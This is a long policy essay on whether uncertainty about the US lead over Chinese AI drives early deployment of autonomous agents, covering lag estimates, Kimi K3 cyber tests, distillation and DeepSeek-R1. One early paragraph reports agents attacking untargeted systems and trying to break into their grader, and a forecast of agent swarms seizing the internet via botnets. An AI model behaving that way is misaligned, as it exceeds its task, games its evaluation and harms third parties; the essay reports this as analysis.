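# Uncertainty about the size of an AI lead and the defensive deployment of agents

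## The case for withholding agents and the knowledge it needs

A company or government that is ahead in artificial intelligence has to decide how much of its technology to release, and how soon. Suppose a developer's newest system can take an instruction such as "find the security holes in our network and close them" and work on it for a day without anyone approving each step. The developer's staff think the nearest competitor is about six months away from anything comparable. They could sell the full system now, or they could sell a limited version that answers questions and drafts code for an engineer to check, and keep the full version in-house until they know how it goes wrong.

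If the developer really is six months ahead, waiting costs it some revenue. If a competitor is only six weeks behind, or secretly has a similar system running already, the developer may lose its customers before it finishes its safety work. The developer doesn't know which is true, and according to one argument about AI competition, this uncertainty will lead it to release early to protect itself.

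### Tools, agents and leads

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its surroundings with little human direction. A *tool* answers or performs a bounded task and leaves the choice of action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, seems to have introduced the distinction in 2011. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a passage in which he explains that a tool works out which action would score highest and reports the result, while an agent goes on to take that action.

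A model can go from tool to agent without any change to the model itself. Someone who pastes her landlord's email into a chat window, asks for a polite reply, reads the draft and sends it is using the model as a tool. The next day she connects the same model to her mailbox and tells it to keep the inbox clear, and by lunchtime it has answered the landlord, moved the plumber to Thursday and paid an invoice. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) makes this point about real products, where an agent's autonomy depends on how somebody has configured the system and its reach depends on what they have connected it to. ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a Drive connection, supplies a browser and the login details, or lets it run code with the right credentials.

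The difference between a tool and an agent is also a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science and finds autonomy in all of them, which it describes as the capacity to choose and carry out a sequence of actions without step-by-step guidance. It then grades autonomy on a scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. This is awkward for a developer that wants to sell only tools, because the agent it withholds may be a particular set-up of a model it already sells, and a customer who can program may be able to rebuild that set-up.

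The *leader* is the developer or state with the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones, and a *rival* is a developer or state that could overtake it. The *lead*, or margin, is the time until a rival can field a system comparable to the leader's. Nobody can measure the lead directly, because it lies in the future, so people usually report the *lag*, which is how long ago the leader had what the rival has now. If a Chinese laboratory published a model in October that matched an American one from March, the lag would be seven months. The lead might be only three months if the Chinese laboratory was speeding up, or more than a year if the Americans had a much better model that they hadn't released.

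Unreleased systems make even the lag between American and Chinese models harder to measure. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, but it dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that American companies often hold their best models internally for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead, though this figure is a personal estimate.

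A leader exercises *restraint* when it chooses not to deploy agents it could deploy. Deploying an agent here means putting it to work for people outside the developer, whether customers, a government or the general public. An *internal model* is a system that the developer has built, and may use itself, but has not released.

### Why a leader would hold back

A developer with a lead can use the time to learn how its agents fail before the public depends on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers used the time for safety work. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents, so researchers would have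 had little to study.

Amodei changed his mind partly because of the speed of recent progress and partly because of an incident in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with more skill could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He heads a company with a stake in the debate, and his forecast may be too pessimistic. Still, the agents in the incident attacked targets that nobody had chosen for them, and this ability to choose targets is what separates agents from tools.

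*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that safety concerns rise with autonomy, because an agent that can do what a user does at a computer can also delete the user's files or spend money from a stored credit card without setting off any warning. A tool can give terrible advice, but somebody has to act on it before it causes harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further and proposes a "Scientist AI", non-agentic by design, as a safer line of development.

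Selling tools also brings in money while the safety work goes on, though how much is disputed. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that the person in the loop becomes the bottleneck. If human checking takes up a fraction *h* of the time a job needs, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole job by at most a factor of 1/*h*. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed, however good its software gets. The essay concludes that users of agents will outcompete users of tools and that a world with only tools is unstable. This is a serious objection to restraint, but it would apply even to a leader who knew the exact size of its lead.

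Withholding agents differs from *pacing*, Amodei's term for slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. A developer can improve its internal models at full speed without releasing any of them, or slow its research and still sell agents. Both policies rely on the lead, however, and Amodei accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. When Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody gave her a clear answer.

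### The argument for deploying early

The opposing argument takes the case for restraint and shows what it needs to know. It runs as follows:

1. The leader would hold its agents back if it knew that no rival could field comparable ones before its own were safe.
2. It does not know this.
3. Being second would cost it more than deploying early.
4. It would not get a warning in time to respond.
5. So it deploys now.

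A leader's uncertainty about the size of its lead isn't enough to support the conclusion. The argument also depends on the harm of being second and the lack of warning. If either were missing, a leader could be very unsure of its lead and still wait.

The easiest part of the case to support is that leaders are unsure of their lead. In January 2026, PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?* collected widely differing estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the gap at "nanoseconds", while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought a Chinese company would need six to 18 months to match the best new American model. In April, Stanford University's AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security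 adviser, still put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Some of these people are measuring different things, but their estimates would give little help to a leader that had to pick a release date, and a few months matter when the technology moves this fast. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that models needed only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

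The claim about cost is much more contestable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) presents it in its starkest form, in a model of two players who each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all human cognitive work. Tan assumes that whoever deploys second gets approximately nothing, and that a catastrophe would hit both players equally, whoever caused it. The harm from a catastrophe then reduces the payoffs from moving first and second equally, so it cancels out when a player compares them, and a bigger danger doesn't make either player wait. The result follows from these assumptions, which are demanding. An agent that books travel or repairs software is far from able to end the contest, and a company that launches such a product second can still make money from it.

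Tan also assumes that the opponent will accelerate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that no actor is guaranteed to race and that an actor that refrains makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. If that is right, a leader that deploys early out of fear may set off the rush it feared. The paper supports its case with the claim that no race was under way, based partly on low government investment and on talent still flowing between countries. That claim was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now, but the argument that restraint influences opponents doesn't depend on it.

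Warning is difficult because a rival's internal models are invisible until the rival uses them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have agreed to pace themselves but can observe each other's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before the other can respond, which makes cheating more tempting. A leader unsure of its lead faces the same delay in seeing what its rival has developed.

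But the warning only has to come early enough for the leader to respond, and how early that is depends on what the leader has ready. A developer with a finished agent on its own servers might respond to a rival's launch within weeks, while one that had stopped building agents would need far longer. It therefore helps to divide *defensive deployment* by timing. Defensive deployment means deploying agents to avoid a loss that a rival or attacker might inflict, rather than for the agents' own returns. It is *pre-emptive* if the leader moves before it knows that the rival has comparable agents, and *reactive* if the leader moves after the rival has shown or fielded them. The five steps lead to pre-emptive deployment, which is unnecessary for a leader that can react in time.

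The argument for defensive deployment also overlooks that releasing an agent can sometimes reduce the lead it is meant to protect. Chinese developers learn from American releases, partly by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk roughly calculates that if distillation and similar methods are worth about six months of progress to China, and American companies hold each model for an extra six months, the balance might hardly change, because Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The figures are loose, and the article acknowledges that there are counterarguments.

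### What the leader is defending

The harm of coming second depends on what the leader stands to lose, which in the simplest case is market share. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that commercial and national competition selects for more agentic systems. A developer that offers only tools can therefore expect to lose some customers to a competitor that sells agents. This loss is usually gradual, and the developer can see it happening. How much it matters also depends on who the competitor is. ChinaTalk doubts that the revenue American companies gave up by slowing down would necessarily go to Chinese ones, so another American company may be the bigger commercial threat.

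A leader may instead be defending a national position. Anthropic, in a pair of scenarios for 2028, states that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI. Donald Trump has said more bluntly that "whoever wins AI wins." *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) contrasts this remark with Amodei's case for pacing. If Trump is right, coming second is close to a total loss, and the argument for moving early becomes very strong.

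*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times the computing power, rather than being a few months ahead in research. More computing power lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments and, if it needs to, put more AI workers into its economy or military. On this view, a leader could withhold its agents for some months and still keep its advantage in computing power. Parrack also considers the objection that the United States might lose its lead by accident, which is another form of the worry about an unknown margin.

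Hospital networks, banks and power companies are also under attack. Writing an exploit is mostly programming, and an attacker with an agent can probe a network around the clock, while defenders who must approve each step work at human speed. The attacker need not be near the frontier, since a criminal group could use a stolen or freely available model, so the leader's margin over its closest rival may not matter. This is probably the best reason to deploy some agents soon, but it only supports giving them to chosen defenders for a defined job, not selling general agents to everyone.

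### A wrong estimate and an uncheckable one

A leader can misjudge the size of its lead, or judge it correctly but have no way to verify it. The leader feels unsure in both cases, but the two problems need different remedies.

Qian describes the first condition. Evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, she notes, yet many Americans still talk as though China were about to pull ahead. She attributes some of this to DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled American observers in January 2025, and some to a habit of counting advantages that don't help China reach the frontier. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds its developers back. A leader that reasons this way will underestimate its lead and may deploy agents unnecessarily. Better analysis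 would help. A leader can also overestimate its lead, in which case it will wait too long and be caught off guard.

Better analysis does much less for a leader whose estimate is already right. If its best guess is six months and the true margin is six months, it still can't rule out a hidden programme. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article, compares the problem with arms control. The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance, and later agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The leader lacks access to what happens inside other laboratories. Amodei's proposal to place third-party evaluators inside AI companies, with access much like an employee's,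 would supply some of it where companies agree, but would reveal nothing about a laboratory that refuses.

Doubt about whether the technology can be built can favour waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that may race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The states are readier to race when they are confident that they can build it. Moderate doubt about whether anybody can build it makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither state is sure there is anything to win. The argument that uncertainty drives early deployment therefore applies to uncertainty about the rival, not to uncertainty in general.

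### What would count as evidence

The clearest support for the argument would be a leader that had planned to withhold an agent until it finished certain safety work, but released it sooner because it feared a rival whose progress it could not see. The argument would also look right if a developer sold only tools while it was confident in its lead, then turned to agents after losing that confidence, even though no rival had shown a comparable agent.

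Several things would count against this argument. A leader might admit that it doesn't know how close its rivals are and withhold its agents anyway. It might release them only after a rival had done so, which would be reactive deployment. Or it might be confident of a long lead and still release them for the income. In that case the first premise fails, and knowing more about the rival would not have led the leader to hold back.

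A developer's public explanation for releasing an agent is weak evidence for or against the argument. A company that wants to sell agents has an obvious motive to mention China, and Qian warns that "get ahead first" can become a permanent reason for not regulating the speed of development. Release dates are better evidence, especially when they can be compared with what the developer believed at the time. The most useful cases are those in which a leader learned something new about the size of its lead. If the argument is right, learning that its rival was far behind should have made the leader more patient. Learning that the rival was close could have led it to release the agent sooner, but the cause would then have been knowledge of the lead rather than uncertainty about it.

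## What an AI lead is and how much estimates of it differ

The argument's second premise is that a leader does not know whether its rivals could deploy comparable agents before the leader's own agents are safe. This is partly because people who call one country "six months ahead" may mean any of several quantities.

### Scores, lags and leads

The simplest quantity is the gap in scores on a benchmark, a standard test that developers run on their models. The lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, and the lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. An analyst can calculate any of these from released models alone or try to account for internal models too, which usually means guessing.

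In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls the lag the backward-looking gap and the lead the forward-looking gap. Estimating the forward-looking gap requires forecasting the rival's computing power, talent and rate of progress. A developer needs that forecast to know how long it can leave a finished agent on its servers.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is useful for seeing how the quantities relate. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, with an allowance for how hard each of them is, and on that scale OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Suppose the best Chinese model is now 5 points below the best American one. Then:

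lag ≈ 5 points ÷ 14 points a year × 12 months ≈ 4.3 months

At 15 points a year, a 5-point gap is a lag of four months. If the American frontier sped up to 25 points a year, the rate scaling01 calculates for Anthropic alone, the same gap would be a lag of only 2.4 months. At the 6 points a year that Epoch reports for models without reasoning, it would be ten months. So the lag in months can shrink because the leader has sped up, even though the rival is no closer to it in ability.

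The lead is the same 5 points divided by the rival's future rate of improvement. A rival that improves by 14 points a year will reach the level of today's best American model in 4.3 months, and one that improves by 20 points a year will reach it in 3. The lag and the lead are equal only if the rival improves as fast over the next few months as the leader did over the last few.

Even the lag is less precise than the formula suggests. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed closed ones since January by averages of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would mean a lag of nearly seven months. Both averages can be right, because the frontier moves in jumps. A new closed model can add several points to the gap in a day, while the lag depends on when the frontier passed the open models' current level.

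### The estimates of late 2026

The smallest recent figure for the US lead over China is 3%. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, published it on 5 October after comparing the top scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The difference is just under 3% of the higher score, which doesn't show how long DeepSeek would need to catch up. The gap between two high scores also looks small as a percentage of either one. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so it would be as fair to report that DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

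*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). The gap can hardly have tripled between April and May and then shrunk again, so Bloomberg and Stanford presumably used different tests.

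The largest recent figure, nine months, is a projection. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and reported that the gap would grow to an estimated nine months if American companies made distillation harder. The article names no source for the nine-month figure. In Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. A leader should treat the nine months as an informed guess about what might happen, not as a measurement of how far behind China was in November.

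In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a narrower question, comparing two Chinese open-weight models with closed ones on hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This range combines results from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a June model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, where the model has to plan and carry out up to 32 steps by itself, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer such simulations, but the simulation is closer to what people fear from agents.

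AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. Press reports tend to leave this warning out. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* opens by citing the figure of four to seven months as a sign that Chinese open-weight models are catching up with America's frontier systems in general.

The American counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged the same GLM-5.2 similar to a February 2026 model on cyber tasks but to a December 2025 model overall, a lag of four months on cyber tasks and six overall. Earlier in the year, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and concluded that the gap was widening, whereas DeepSeek's own report placed the model roughly level with much newer American ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed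 the gap holding steady, and suggests that CAISI, as part of the US government, has a political agenda. CAISI may have one, but it tested the model privately, and a developer can train towards public benchmarks more easily than towards tests it has never seen.

| Estimate | Date | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | October 2026 | Best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times |
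| 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Data from 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models on the ECI | Epoch AI |
| 4 months on average | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI | Epoch AI |
| 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber only | AISI |
| About 8 months | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields | CAISI, in The Decoder |
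| Up to 9 months | November 2026 | Projection that depends on less distillation | Tom's Hardware |

These figures can differ even if all of them are correct. Some are percentages and others are months, and the open-weight estimates leave out Chinese models whose developers keep them closed. The rows in the table also cover different periods, since the longest series ends before most of the models in the other rows existed.

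Leaving aside the percentages and the projection, most of the estimates fall between four and eight months. Under any of these estimates, a leader whose safety work needs one more month has little reason to hurry. If the work needs a year, a rival would probably catch up before it is finished under nearly all of them. The uncertainty matters most to a leader that needs about six months, because it could choose a respectable estimate above or below that figure.

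### Kimi K3

The estimates differ almost as widely when they all concern one model. On 16 July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which immediately topped a coding leaderboard run by the benchmarking company Arena. Within a week, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told him, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

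An analyst could conclude from respectable data that the lead is a matter of weeks. K3 ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, and scaling01 calculates from that index that K3 lags by 1.2 to 1.6 months. Using the ECI, scaling01 gets a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months by finding the American models just above and just below K3, or 6.1 months by comparing the two countries' trend lines. scaling01 prefers the ECI because Artificial Analysis sets its index's weights by hand, gives more than half the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is. But K3's ECI score was preliminary and relied partly on results that Moonshot had published itself.

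K3 did much worse in the hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious result, making the target run the attacker's own code, while the strongest American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, which would have been remarkable a few months earlier.

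In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire said that this assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The text of the assessment gives no lag in months, so McGuire probably read his figure from its chart of cyber scores over time. K3's position on that chart is uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark, whereas the testers had several for every other model.

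Which of these results a leader should use depends on what kind of agent it is withholding. If the agent can break into networks, the cyber tests suggest that K3 is not a close substitute. If it mainly writes software, the coding leaderboard is a better guide than K3's failure to attack a browser for judging how soon customers could switch to a competitor.

### Why a lag of six months may not give six months of safety

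Even if the leader concludes that its rival is six months behind, it can't plan on six months of safety work, because the rival may take more or less time than the leader did to make the same progress.

The lead can be longer than the lag. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, around 7 March 2027. That gap of 11 months is roughly twice K3's lag, because Mythos Preview was such a large jump. But the 11 months run from April, so fewer than eight remained when K3 came out in July. If Moonshot kept to its own trend, it would reach that level by 23 December, about five months after K3's release. These dates assume that past trends continue, and they depend on an ECI score for Mythos Preview that analysts have had to estimate from Anthropic's own version of the index.

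Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is one way for a rival to progress faster than the leader did. Companies at the frontier now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from its successes. This takes more than half of American firms' computing resources, and a rival that distils the finished model can skip much of that computation. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. The method also works on a competitor's model. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, counted more than 180 million messages that five Chinese firms had collected from its models in five months. The FBI and two other American agencies also accused Chinese developers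 of this practice on 8 September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The copying can be quick. In October the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. One of these, an update of V4.1 Flash, came out on 17 October, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra in early September, so if the report is right, a rival needed about six weeks to use an American release to improve its own model.

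McGuire points out, however, that distillation replaces only part of the training process, and that China still needs advanced chips for the rest. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can go faster than the boat for a while but never overtakes it. A rival that depends on copying may also take longer to match an internal model than its lag suggests, because it cannot query that model.

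This protection is weaker than it looks for a leader that withholds its agents but sells tools, such as chat access to the same model, because rivals can still train on the model's answers.

American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99% and may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, but it admits the reduction may not last. If the measures hold, rivals will slow down and the lead will grow, but analysts' earlier measurements of the lag won't reflect this.

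The rival may also have a better model than any it has released, in which case the leader has less time than a comparison of released models suggests.

### Internal models and the delay before release

Outsiders can rarely tell how long a developer has had a model before releasing it. Mythos Preview is one of the few cases with dates. As scaling01 notes, Anthropic's system card, the technical report that comes with a model, shows that employees had access from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch on 7 April. The February version may not have been the same as the one Anthropic launched, and one model can't establish what is normal. Still, six weeks is in the same range as the two months that ChinaTalk adds to the American lead for unreleased models.

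In the dispute over K3, a lag of 1.5 months calculated from release dates would double if the American company had already been using its model for six weeks before releasing it. In July scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished stronger models and were holding them back, partly because the legal position on releasing them was unclear. By mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The Korea Times takes this as a sign that positions in the race are fluid. Some of those models may well have existed in July, and if so, part of K3's fall reflected a gap that already existed then but became visible only when the models were released.

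The leader knows what unreleased models it has, so it can and should add its own release delay to public estimates of its lead. Otherwise, it will underestimate how far ahead it is. It can't make the same correction for its rivals. Chinese companies usually release models quickly, but not always. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, the numbers a user would need to run the model independently, because of cybersecurity risks. If Chinese developers hold back more of their strongest models as they become more dangerous, release dates will become a less reliable indication of which models China has.

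### What more testing can and cannot settle

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress towards the frontier one of the biggest unknowns in AI security and reported widespread confusion in the industry over how to measure AI risk. Better measurement would help with only some of what a leader doesn't know.

Testing can reduce *measurement error*. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model from April 2026, an ECI score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. At 14 points a year, that interval covers about nine months of progress, which is longer than most estimates of the lag itself. It overlaps with the interval for GPT-5.5, which came out three days later and scored 158.2. The gap between the two models may be less uncertain than the overlap implies, because an error in a shared benchmark can push both scores the same way. More tasks would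 narrow the intervals. The joint assessment of K3 is an obvious one to extend, since the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests the two institutes could run. But more testing won't decide whether coding or hacking is the better measure of a lead. The leader has to decide that by looking at the agent it is thinking of withholding.

*Concealment* is a different problem, because testers can test only the models they can access. A leader may also learn little from their results about the resources behind a model. McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, anyone who estimated Moonshot's speed from the chips it could legally buy would have expected a weaker or later model.

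Leaders have some private evidence about their rivals. OpenAI traced much of a distillation campaign to people linked with Moonshot by examining requests to its own models. It found a network of more than 15,000 users, whose activity began on 1 July, and says it had shut the network down by 28 July, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. A company can learn from such records what a rival is trying to copy, and perhaps which abilities the rival still lacks. It would need disclosure or inspection to find out what the rival has already built.

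The remaining source of uncertainty is *unpredictable progress*. It would make the lead uncertain even if every laboratory disclosed all its work, because the rival doesn't know how its next training run will turn out either. In July, scaling01's trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index showed Moonshot overtaking Anthropic by February 2027. In August, the best Chinese models scored 60 on that index and Anthropic's leading model scored 63. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported, Moonshot's best model scored 47 and Anthropic's scored 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable, but newer American models had also moved ahead.

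The US government had meanwhile tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed its releases because it could get fewer advanced chips. No test of K3 or GLM-5.2 in July could have revealed this to a leader, because officials and companies had not yet made those decisions. Regular testing would have shown the leader sooner that the trend had changed, which is much more useful to a leader that reviews its decision every month than to one that has promised to wait a year.

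## DeepSeek-R1: what the surprise changed in American release plans

In January 2025 American AI companies seemed to learn that their lead over China was much smaller than they had thought. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released a model called R1 that roughly matched the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling. On 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17%. That night Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI had launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, a few days earlier, and it launched two more products within about a week of his promise.

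The argument for early deployment predicts that a leader that loses confidence in its margin will hurry its agents out, and this sequence looks like an example. But OpenAI had discussed several of these releases before R1 appeared, so its plans can be compared with what it did.

### What DeepSeek had already shown

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. On 20 November DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of R1 on its website and claimed that it matched o1-preview on the competition mathematics problems in AIME and MATH. DeepSeek also promised to publish the model, though The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* (2024) noted that it gave no date. Two months before the market fell, anyone following DeepSeek therefore knew that, by its own account, it was about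 two months behind OpenAI in mathematical reasoning and would release an open version.

DeepSeek revealed more in December, when it released V3, the general model on which it built R1. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it claimed performance comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading American models, and a training cost of $5.576 million. It also said it had used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. DeepSeek had described an internal model in a public paper and let people try a preview of it, which was unusual for a rival.

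In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published two days after the market fell, Amodei called V3 the real innovation and wrote that Anthropic had taken notice of it a month earlier. He had an obvious reason to sound unsurprised, but the claim is plausible because the V3 report was public and a competitor would have been careless not to read it.

### How close R1 came to o1

R1 also taught the leaders how easily a competitor could reproduce OpenAI's advance. Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained almost entirely by trial and error. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked which were right. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the others in its group:

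A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *r* is the answer's own reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Over the whole run, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

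Nobody had to write worked solutions or grade the reasoning. A company with a strong general model and many questions with checkable answers could do the same, and several companies had both. R1 went through further training stages, partly because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

DeepSeek published these comparisons between the finished R1 and o1:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
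|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, somewhat behind in science and code editing, and far behind in factual knowledge. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. Small differences between the two models' scores therefore mean little.

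R1 was also not an agent. It could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek acknowledged this limitation in January, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated it in September, when the work passed peer review. R1 therefore showed OpenAI that a rival had caught up with one of its products, but not that DeepSeek had anything comparable to Operator. If OpenAI hurried an agent out because of R1, it did so pre-emptively.

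DeepSeek's plans gave some reason to expect a Chinese agent before long. The company thought training a model to use tools would not be hard and expected to manage it in the next version. But it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because each test took too long to run, and R1 improved less there than in mathematics. Work that takes many steps is slow to check, so reinforcement learning was harder to apply to agents than to exam questions.

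### Cost and attention

DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.576 million caught the public's attention. The figure is based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers only the final training run of V3 and leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Bank of America called the claim "misleading" for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That criticism was harsh, since DeepSeek had stated the exclusion right after giving the figure.

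Amodei accepted the number but disputed the comparison people drew from it. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was perhaps a factor of two behind the best American models on the same scale. A Chinese model that cost an eighth as much as a year-old American one would then match the trend (4 × 2 = 8). If Sonnet cost $30 million or $40 million, V3 was only five to seven times cheaper. The factor of two is Amodei's guess, and without it V3 would look cheaper than the trend predicts.

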